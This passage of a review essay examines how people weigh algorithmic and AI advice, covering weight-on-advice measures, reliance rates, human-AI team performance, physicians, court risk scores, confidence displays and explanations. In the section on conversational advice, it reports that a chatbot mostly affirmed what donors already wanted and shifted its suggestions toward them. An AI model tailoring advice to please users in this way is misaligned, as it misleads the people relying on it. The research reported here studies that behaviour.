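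Randomly assigning people one of two different recommendations gives a cleaner measure of influence than the weight on advice. Changes that people would have made without advice should be much the same in both groups, so comparing the groups cancels them out. Choi and colleagues found that 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into participants' final portfolios (95 percent interval 30 to 43 percent).

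The same method would work for house prices. An experimenter could tell one group that an algorithm estimated a house's price at 300 and tell another group that it estimated 260. If the groups' final estimates averaged 232 and 217, the difference of 15 would be 37.5 percent of the difference of 40 in the advice. The method would work even if everyone's final estimates tended to drift upward.

Overconfidence may partly explain why participants didn't move closer to the advice. 27 percent of participants said their original portfolio had offered both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3 percent were right by Choi and colleagues' calculations. Participants who wrongly believed this moved about 14 percent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 percent for the others. But they answered the question after deciding, so some may have adopted the belief to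 justify ignoring the advice.

Choi and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, which similarly found that when decision makers combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's, they adjusted the weights only slightly according to which forecast was more informative. Students in the rainfall experiments weighed advice from human colleagues in much the same way.

### Advice from a human and an algorithm combined

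Judges often receive an algorithm's output through another person, such as an analyst who adjusts a computer's sales forecast. This combined advice deserves more weight if the person adds independent information. Suppose the judge's typical error is 10, and an expert and an algorithm each have a typical error of 5. If all the errors are independent, the average of the expert's and algorithm's estimates has a typical error of 3.5, and the best weight for it is 0.89, compared with 0.80 for either estimate alone. If the expert mostly copies the algorithm, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best weight for the average is only 0.81. Describing advice as "human and AI" can therefore suggest two independent opinions when the advice contains little more information than one.

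Evidence on how people treat hybrid advice, which combines human and algorithmic estimates, is still thin. At the 2026 conference session where Helmer and colleagues presented their meta-analysis, another talk covered both hybrid advice and advice from algorithms alone. The session's summary reports algorithm appreciation and no aversion. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* examines the related case of human-in-the-loop systems, in which people help produce the algorithm's output.

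In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, all participants received the same number as advice. One group read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and the other read that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.30 under the first description and 0.45 under the second. At least in that case, people gave human estimates more weight when they thought an algorithm had processed them.

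### When the advice is a conversation

Researchers in this field usually fix the algorithm's advice in advance and present it as a number or a short recommendation, as *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) points out. People who consult a chatbot can instead ask questions, raise objections and explain what they want. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested conversational advice with a real decision about money.

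Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a chat. Those who chatted with an advisor stated a non-binding amount beforehand. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

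They rated the AI advisors as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, with differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The AI advisors also gave more facts and reasons, and wrote 525 words per conversation compared with 64.5 for the human advisors. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

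Only 64 percent of people in the human condition believed the advisor was human, although the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone. Restricting the analysis to those who believed it did not change the result for donations.

This is good evidence that a large advantage in ratings need not produce a visible change in behaviour, but much weaker evidence that people gave the advice no weight. When advisors suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so the amounts suggested could hardly have produced a difference in donations. A participant who planned to give £27, heard a suggestion of £36 and gave it a weight of 0.4 would add £3.60. Only 63.9 percent of the AI conversations included a suggested amount, so if everyone behaved like her, the average donation would rise by £2.30. The 95 percent interval extended £3.90 on each side of the AI group's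 average, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

Conversation also makes the weight of advice harder to measure. The ratio requires a number from the advisor, but human advisors suggested one in only 33.3 percent of conversations, and AI advisors in about two thirds. If a researcher dropped the other conversations, those that remained might be unusual, because people who are unsure may be more likely to ask for an amount. The researcher also couldn't calculate a weight for a participant who changed her donation after hearing how malaria nets save lives, if nobody had mentioned a figure.

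Even when the advice is a number, that number may depend on the judge. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how much to give, it allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions were close to those of the human advisors, and they think this is because it accommodated the user's perspective. They classified 87 percent of the AI advisors as affirming what the participant wanted to do, compared with 47 percent of the human advisors.

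Suppose a participant tells a chatbot she plans to give £20, and it suggests £40. She settles on £30. By the usual ratio, she has given the advice a weight of 0.50, because she moved halfway toward it. But the chatbot would have recommended £97 if she hadn't mentioned her plan. Measured against that figure, she moved only 13 percent of the way toward the chatbot's recommendation, while the chatbot moved 74 percent of the way toward her plan. The judge-advisor model treats advice as separate from the judge's initial estimate, but here the chatbot based its advice partly on that estimate.

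Researchers could avoid much of this problem by using the design of the pension experiment. They could instruct some chatbots to argue for donating £20 and others to argue for £60, assign participants to them at random, and divide the difference in average donations by £40. The result would include all participants, even those whose chatbot never named an amount, and would measure the influence of arguments as well as numbers. If human advisors followed the same two instructions, researchers could also test whether people respond differently to an algorithm in conversation.

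## When people follow wrong algorithmic advice or reject right advice

The average weight people give an algorithm's advice doesn't show whether they followed it in the right cases. Suppose a buyer estimates what two houses will sell for, then sees a property website's algorithmic valuations. The first house will sell for £250,000. She estimates £240,000, and the algorithm estimates £300,000 because it doesn't account for a short lease. The second will sell for £300,000. She estimates £250,000, and the algorithm estimates £300,000. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.5 both times, her final estimate for the first house is £270,000, which doubles her error from £10,000 to £20,000. Her final estimate for the second is £275,000, which halves her error, though following the advice fully would have removed it. Her average weight of 0.5 doesn't show that she relied too much on the algorithm for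 the first house and too little for the second.

The judge-advisor model predicts that people will sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes reject right advice. A judge usually can't see whether a particular recommendation is right, so she weighs it by what she believes about the advisor, and that belief changes little from one case to the next. She will therefore follow some wrong advice from an algorithm with a good reputation, and if she discounts all advice, she will make too little use of the algorithm when it is right.

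### One hundred cases

How often people follow an algorithm is just as uninformative when they choose between answers. Suppose a person facing 100 yes-or-no cases would get 70 right alone, and an algorithm gets 80 right. They disagree on 30 cases, and the algorithm is right on 20 of those. On the 70 cases where they agree, both are right 60 times and both are wrong 10 times. The person follows the algorithm in two-thirds of the disagreements, which is 20 cases, but her final score depends on which 20:

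| How she picks the 20 cases | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.3 | 6.7 | 77 |
| Slightly better than at random | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Much better than at random | 18 | 2 | 86 |

Her adherence is the same in all three rows. If she picks at random which recommendations to reject, she does worse than the algorithm alone. If she could always tell who was right, she would score 90. She beats the algorithm only if she rejects more of its wrong recommendations than of its right ones. In the middle row she rejects five of each, so she matches the algorithm's score.

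In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that separate these cases. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for them, which amount to this:

relative AI reliance = right advice followed / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = own right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

The rates are 67 and 33 percent if the person picks at random, 75 and 50 percent in the middle row, and 90 and 80 percent in the last. Someone who always follows the algorithm scores 100 and 0, and someone who never does scores 0 and 100, so the two rates need to be read together. Researchers also label the same behaviour differently. Dropping a wrong answer for right advice is "beneficial over-reliance" under one scheme listed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), but appropriate or correct under others.

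Both rates are calculated with hindsight. If nothing about a case hints at who is right, the person should follow the algorithm in all 30 disagreements, since it is right in two-thirds of them. Her relative self-reliance would then be zero, even though she had no better policy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo et al., 2024) addresses this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It measures separately the loss from relying on the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

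Suppose a rational person could score 90 by using the details of each case. A person who follows 20 recommendations at random scores 77. She follows the algorithm as often as she should, so she loses all 13 points by failing to tell good advice from bad. Another person also scores 77, but follows only nine recommendations, eight of them right. The highest possible score from following just nine is 79, so 11 of her 13 lost points come from following too few. Training in how to spot the algorithm's errors would help the first person a great deal and the second very little.

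If the details are uninformative, however, the best possible score is 80, and the random follower loses about 3 points only because they follow the advice too rarely. Researchers therefore need to know what information people had before they can say what went wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that people make more accurate decisions when an AI's stated confidence helps them tell its good advice from its bad. Participants received advice from AIs that were each correct 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this separation by AUC, the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one. Each 0.1 increase in AUC improved people's final accuracy, relative to the better of the person and the AI alone, by about 2 percentage points.

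### Do people and AI do better together?

Most people who receive an algorithm's advice do better than they would alone but worse than the algorithm. The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. A positive value means people with AI did better than the comparison.

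| People with AI compared with | Hedges' g | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, on decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People alone, where they were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

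In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, so these are mostly judge-advisor systems. The result for creating content is based on only 34 effects and is consistent with no gain.

The last two rows show the largest contrast. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Their example is an earlier study in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying images of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI.

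The birds result requires some ability to tell good advice from bad, because people who follow advice at random end up with an accuracy between their own and the AI's. The hotel result doesn't require that ability, since following the AI in a random 78 percent of disagreements would also have produced 69 percent accuracy.

But this contrast can arise even if better performers are no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the 100-case example, a person who follows right advice half the time and wrong advice a fifth of the time scores 78, below the algorithm's 80. If she instead gets 80 right alone and the algorithm gets 70, the same habits give her a score of 81, higher than she or the algorithm scores alone. When the algorithm is more accurate, it is right in most disagreements, so a person who leans toward her own answers rejects a lot of right advice and has few of the algorithm's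 errors to catch.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a related problem, the "dominance trap", in seven clinical case studies. When an algorithm performs much better than people, they can gradually lose the habit of correcting it, and errors they might have caught then go through.

"The better of the two" is a somewhat harsh benchmark, because researchers pick the winner after seeing the results, while an organisation would have to know it in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues could also use only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effects varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any one system.

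The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing the searching, screening and data extraction. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 effects in 420 papers) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals of the two analyses overlap, so this is not evidence that the shortfall has grown.

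The agreement is informative because almost all the papers are new, but the less favourable figure comes from only 171 effects, about 9 percent of the total. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and describe this as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

### Wrong advice from language models

To test whether a good reputation leads people to accept wrong advice, an experimenter can have an advisor build a good record and then argue for a wrong answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with the model in short text chats and answered them again. The model argued for the right answer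 in all, half or none of the first four chats, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth chat, it argued against whatever the student had answered.

When the model had been right in every earlier chat, 95 percent of students switched to its answer in the fifth. The share was 80 percent when the model had been right half the time and 61 percent when it had always been wrong. Of the 24 students who had the right answer and a model with a perfect record, 23 gave up their answer.

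These 24 students over-relied in the case-level sense, but they had good reason to follow the model. They felt unsure about the fifth question, and the model had been right all four times before. The 61 percent is much harder to defend, because when there are only two options and the advisor is always wrong, the other option is always correct. Many students followed this model even though they had noticed its errors, rating how often it was wrong at 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

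Across all three groups, students switched 76 percent of the time when the model was right and 82 percent when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their relative AI reliance was therefore 76 percent and their relative self-reliance 18 percent. They showed no ability to tell the model's good arguments from its bad ones. Their accuracy on the fifth question was 51 percent before the chat and 47 percent after it. Following the model more or less often couldn't have changed their accuracy much, because Jones and colleagues had arranged for the model to be right about half the time.

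People followed helpful models more than unhelpful ones only when they learned the correct answers. Summarising four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, people followed consistently helpful models 67 percent of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent. This seriously limits learning from experience, because people often ask a chatbot about things they can't check, or learn the outcome only months later.

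Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender". They gave participants problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tests whether people override a first intuition and think again. Some participants could consult a chatbot, without knowing that the researchers had set it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). These participants consulted it about half the time and accepted 93 percent of its right answers, according to Gizmodo.

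Participants in the study accepted wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, though accounts differ on the exact rate for wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports 80 percent, while Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports 73.2 percent across 1,372 participants.

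These percentages probably overstate the harm the chatbot did. People could consult it before settling on an answer, so some of those who accepted a wrong answer would have made a mistake without it, especially on problems where the first intuition is often wrong. PsyPost reports that in an experiment with 450 people, those who received a small bonus and immediate feedback rejected 42 percent of the faulty advice, compared with 20 percent for the rest.

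People may be less careful when a model is wrong. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants answered correctly 67 percent of the time when the model's answer was right and 25 percent when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they were slightly more confident and asked fewer follow-up questions. The model may have been wrong on questions where people's own intuitions were also wrong, which would have made its errors look plausible.

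Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode about 40 percent of wrong advice. Case-level rates can miss people who would have declined to answer without the advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to decline when they receive AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

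### Doctors and a model with citations

Professionals in their own field do better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a language model that looks up medical sources, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

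| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician finished right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |

The physicians followed CORA in 64.3 percent of the cases where it was right and they were wrong (relative AI reliance), and kept their own answer in 64.6 percent of the cases where it was wrong and they were right (relative self-reliance). They followed its wrong advice in the other 35 percent of those latter cases.

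The physicians missed more correct answers by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice, although the paper's title stresses false reliance. They gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong and failed to correct a wrong answer 61 times when it was right. By the counts in the paper, CORA was right in 87.5 percent of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always adopting its answer. Chanda and colleagues regard abandoning a correct answer as the more dangerous error, and for some diagnoses it may be, but the counts alone don't show that it did more harm here.

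The physicians also rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer. When they saw support, they followed right advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when they saw none. But they resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time when they saw support, compared with 92 percent when they saw none. The judge-advisor model predicts this pattern if physicians treat a citation as a sign of an individual recommendation's quality. However, the figures for wrong advice come from only 23 decisions with apparent support and 25 without. Physicians who had already accepted CORA's answer may also have been more inclined to judge that its citations supported it.

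### Misjudging one's own competence

A person can judge an algorithm's accuracy correctly and still reject its advice because she overrates her own. Suppose she gets 70 percent of two-option questions right, the algorithm gets 80 percent right, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the algorithm is right 63 percent of the time, so she should follow it. But if she believes she gets 85 percent right, she will expect the algorithm to be right in only 41 percent of disagreements, so she will keep her own answer every time and gain nothing from the advice.

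He and colleagues tested this with 249 people, who answered four-option logic questions, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their answers. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six. After the first set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

| Participants' estimate of their own score | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
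|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Accurate | 58% | 41% | 61% |
| Too high | 27% | 27% | 45% |

People who overestimated their scores followed right advice less than half as often as people who judged themselves accurately. He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads people to rely too little on advice.

But the way they sorted participants could produce much of this difference. They counted a participant as overestimating if she guessed a higher score than she actually got on the same six questions after advice. Rejecting right advice lowered her score, which made her more likely to land in that group whatever she thought of herself. The group's relative self-reliance also suggests this problem. Its members kept only 27 percent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, which is hard to explain by overconfidence alone, because people who cling to their own answers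 should keep the right ones. That figure is rough, since each participant saw just two wrong recommendations in the set.

He and colleagues then gave some participants a tutorial that exposed their mistakes. People who had overestimated themselves improved a little on the next six questions, though not significantly by the researchers' strict threshold. Among people who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73 to 55 percent. The researchers suspect the tutorial made them feel superior to the AI. Chance is a simpler explanation for at least some of the change, because people whose first scores were unusually high or low tend to score closer to average next time. The tutorial had no significant effect on the second set as a whole.

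A better test would measure people's opinion of themselves before they receive any advice, using different questions. The mechanism remains plausible, since Logg and colleagues' participants chose the algorithm less often when the alternative was their own judgment than when it was another person's. The size of the effect is still uncertain.

### Court judges and risk scores

In the United States, many court judges see a computed risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, combines nine factors about the defendant. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews how such scores affect judges' decisions.

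The strongest evidence comes from the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Court judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but they made about as many mistakes of each kind as court judges who did not see it.

The 70 percent figure is a poor measure of the assessment's influence, because it includes decisions that the court judges would have made anyway. Error rates may have stayed the same because the recommendations rarely changed a decision, or because they improved some decisions and worsened about as many others. Following the recommendations more often wouldn't necessarily have helped. In an analysis of bail decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions court judges made without it, and were needlessly harsh.

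Researchers can't simply calculate how often court judges follow wrong advice or reject right advice about jailing defendants before trial. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial or committed a crime. Researchers can therefore usually check a judge's override of the algorithm only when the judge released the defendant.

Angelova and colleagues worked around this by using the random assignment of cases to court judges. Some of the 62 court judges they studied did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, which suggests they had found useful information the algorithm lacked. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

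Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. They cite frequent overrides and a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the influence of recommendations on sentencing fell over time. This is good evidence that court judges don't simply hand their decisions to a computer, but a court judge who overrides many recommendations can still over-rely on the algorithm in particular cases by following wrong ones. Overrides can also introduce errors. In Stevenson and Doleac's data, departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

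### When disagreeing is costly

An official may follow a recommendation she doesn't believe because a mistake would have worse consequences for her if she had gone against it. A court judge who releases a defendant after an algorithm recommended jail may face criticism or an audit if the defendant commits a crime. If the algorithm had also favoured release, she could point to its recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a model around this extra penalty. They add that people might mind such mistakes more even when nobody would penalize them, if they treat the recommendation as a reference point and dislike losses relative to it.

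Without the extra cost, the court judge should jail a defendant when her estimate of the risk exceeds

cost of wrongly jailing / (cost of wrongly jailing + cost of wrongly releasing)

Suppose wrongly jailing someone costs 1 and wrongly releasing someone costs 3, so the threshold is 1/4, or 25 percent. Now suppose that a wrongful release costs her personally another 2 if the algorithm recommended jail, and a wrongful jailing costs her another 1 if it recommended release. Her thresholds become:

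| Recommendation | Calculation | She jails if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / (1 + 3) | 25% |
| Jail | 1 / (1 + 3 + 2) | 17% |
| Release | (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 3) | 40% |

The judge's estimate of the risk in each row already reflects everything she knows, including the algorithm's recommendation. At 20 percent, she thinks the defendant should go free, but she jails him if the algorithm recommended jail. At 30 percent, she thinks he should be in jail, but she releases him if the algorithm recommended release. In both cases she sets aside her own information about the defendant, which is the main thing she could have added to the algorithm's information.

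The weighted blend can't represent this behaviour because it assumes that advice affects the final answer only by moving the judge's estimate. Here, the recommendation changes her decision while her estimate stays the same. A researcher who saw only her decisions would overestimate her trust in the algorithm, but could avoid this error by asking her for both a risk estimate and a decision. If her decisions followed the recommendations more closely than her estimates did, the consequences of deviating could explain the gap.

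The argument is theoretical, and court judges override recommendations frequently, which shows that any reluctance to do so is often too weak to determine their decisions. However, McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Albright, which found that recommendations changed how court judges weighed risks in bail decisions. A court judge is also likely to be more afraid of overriding a recommendation to jail than one to release, because a defendant who commits a crime after release exposes her mistake, while a harmless defendant in jail rarely does.

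Better information about the algorithm's accuracy wouldn't remove this kind of over-reliance, because the official may already know exactly how accurate it is. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest instead that the algorithm give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain, so that she can act on her own estimate without the extra penalty.

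## How presentation changes the weight given to an algorithm

A buyer can give the same valuation more or less weight depending on how a property website presents it. It can matter whether the site shows the valuation before or after she writes down her own, whether it adds a confidence score or a list of reasons, whether it lets her adjust the figure, and whether it shows the valuation only when it is likely to help.

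A change like this can help by bringing her average weight closer to what the algorithm's accuracy warrants, or by helping her tell right valuations from wrong ones. If it only makes her follow the algorithm more often, whether it helps depends on how good the algorithm is. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the algorithm is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Suppose a new display makes the judge accept an extra fifth of the advice she disagrees with, whether it is right or wrong. She gains four right answers and loses two. If she were right in 20 of the disagreements and the algorithm in 10, she would gain two and lose four.

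### Whose answer comes first

A judge who sees the algorithm's advice along with the question may start from its number and never form an independent view. If she answers first, her estimate is independent, but she may then be reluctant to change it.

Suppose the buyer's typical error is 10, the algorithm's errors are independent of hers, and she gives its valuation a weight of 0.3 if she answers first and 0.5 if she sees it at once. If the algorithm's typical error is 5, her final estimate has a typical error of 7.2 when she answers first and 5.6 when she sees the valuation at once. If the algorithm's typical error is 20, answering first is better, with a typical error of 9.2 instead of 11.2.

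When the advisor is human, the blindfold studies suggest that people favour their own opinion whether or not they have written it down. With algorithms, it does seem to matter whether people record their opinion before seeing the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the assessment and could revise their diagnosis.

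| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which experts usually agree, where the correct answer is most certain. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once agreed with it 96 percent of the time when it was right and 38 percent when it was wrong, a gap of 58 points. The gap was 60 points for those who gave their own answer first. The order therefore changed how often radiologists agreed with the AI, but apparently not how well they told right advice from wrong. Overall accuracy was 91 percent for the first group and 90 percent for the second, below the AI's 94 percent.

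Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice hardly used it. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5 percent of those where they disagreed with the AI. Anchoring was also weak for findings that needed immediate care, where a mistake could be most serious. Radiologists who saw the advice first reported 67 percent of the urgent findings the AI had flagged, compared with 65 percent for those who answered first. For other flagged findings, the rates were 76 and 65 percent. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 19 radiologists.

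Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had a tool used in Catalan prisons in mind when they wrote *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Prison officials see a computed rating of an inmate's risk of reoffending, then press a button to confirm or modify it. They reportedly disagree with the rating only 3.2 percent of the time, though just 18 percent of inmates with a high rating go on to reoffend. Neither figure shows how often the officials would have reached the same rating without the tool.

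In the experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the third. The wrong assessment reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging for themselves. *Judge first, then ask*, an online training module that summarises the results, reports that people who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but did worse than the others when it was right. Part of this follows from the design, because advice can't mislead a judgment that came before it. The comparison therefore shows little about how people who judge first use the advice afterwards.

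*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* provides the best evidence that answering first can also help people tell good advice from bad. Physicians in the study made diagnoses while thinking aloud. Those who received the AI's advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those who received no advice were the least accurate. Physicians who answered first also studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. This may be why they gained more than the veterinary radiologists, who saw only the AI's flags and confidence scores, without its reasoning.

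Experts don't always welcome a correction after they have given their own answer. *The Devil's Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, warns that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior doctors' professional identity. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) concludes from earlier studies that experts who answer first make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

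In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, measured from their unaided assessments, and they moved further toward the advice when they had to hurry. Experiments without a time limit may therefore understate how much busy clinicians rely on their software.

### Confidence scores and hidden uncertainty

A confidence score affects how much weight people give a single recommendation. People follow confident human advisors even when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, but a developer can check an algorithm's scores against past outcomes. If the scores are calibrated, the algorithm is right in, for example, 80 percent of the cases where it shows 80 percent confidence.

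Suppose a judge gets 70 percent of yes-or-no cases right, in both the easier half and the harder half. An independent algorithm gets 95 percent of the easier half right and 65 percent of the harder half. The judge takes the algorithm's confidence scores at face value and follows its advice whenever the score is above 70 percent.

| Confidence shown on the two halves | When she follows the algorithm | Her accuracy |
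|---|---|---|
| 95% and 65% (calibrated) | On the easier half | 82.5% |
| 99% and 90% (too high) | Always | 80% |
| 65% and 55% (too low) | Never | 70% |

All three displays separate the easier cases from the harder ones, but only the calibrated scores let her judge when to stop following the algorithm. Calibration isn't enough by itself. An algorithm that was right 80 percent of the time and always showed 80 percent confidence would be calibrated overall, but she would always follow it and get 80 percent right. Participants in *Beyond Accuracy* did better when an AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, which a constant score can't do.

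People can also react to a confidence display in ways that the numbers don't justify. The veterinary radiologists saw a red triangle beside any finding to which the AI gave at least 60 percent confidence. Among those who saw the AI's output immediately, the share who reported a finding rose from 20 percent when the AI's confidence was 55 to 59 percent to 48 percent when it was 60 to 65 percent. Among those who gave their own answer first, the share rose only from 25 to 40 percent. This second group almost never revised a diagnosis, so most of its 15-point rise must come from the X-rays themselves. The triangle probably accounts for about 13 points of the first group's 28-point rise, although everyone could see the exact confidence.

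Many displays give no sign of uncertainty. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a field experiment covering 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission and converted it into a score from 1 to 10. The models differed only in which past applicants they were trained on and were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, about two points apart on average.

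Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of two models' scores the admissions officers saw. The officers did not see the other score or any indication that the score shown was uncertain. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21).

The researchers conclude that the choice of model left the officers' decisions largely unaffected, and they rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. An effect of that size would be small across the whole pool, but because only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, it would raise an applicant's chance by roughly a quarter. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

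Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but discounted small differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether officers recognised bad scores, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. The university presented the score as a guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation. The experiment did not test how the officers would have responded to a stated range, such as 5 to 8.

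The simplest way to state uncertainty is a general warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells with a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one kind of pattern. People warned about errors misclassified those patterns 32 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people who used the AI without a warning and 4 percent for people who worked without the AI. In the second phase, the error rate fell to 15 percent in the warned group and 24 percent in the unwarned AI group. The warning may have had so little effect at first because a warning changes the judge's general opinion of the advisor but doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong.

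### Explanations

An explanation, like a confidence score, affects how much weight the judge gives to a single recommendation. It can help her tell whether the recommendation is right if it contains something she can check. If the website discloses that it assumed a 999-year lease, a buyer who has read the 60-year lease knows to distrust the valuation. But she can't check the figure if the only explanation is that the location added £40,000, and the detail may just make the valuation seem more careful.

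Explanations often seem to do more to persuade people than to help them judge the advice. When CORA's citations seemed to support its answer, the physicians in that experiment followed more of its right advice but also resisted much less of its wrong advice. He and colleagues found that explanations that broke the AI's reasoning on logic questions into its logical parts improved neither people's judgment of their own competence nor their ability to rely on the AI in the right cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study in which people given explanations based on each case's features still followed 62.5 percent of the wrong recommendations.

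He and colleagues also note that in earlier studies, explanations improved performance only when the AI was more accurate than both the people alone and the best team of people and AI. We would expect this if explanations mainly raise adherence, because following an AI more often helps people only if the AI is usually right when they disagree. If explanations helped people find the AI's errors, they should also improve performance when the AI is less accurate than the people.

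*From Evidence to Decision* discusses a more radical alternative, evaluative AI, in which the system gives the judge evidence but no recommendation and leaves the conclusion to her. This removes an answer she might anchor on, but if the algorithm is much more accurate than she is, she also loses its most useful output.

### Feedback and the freedom to adjust

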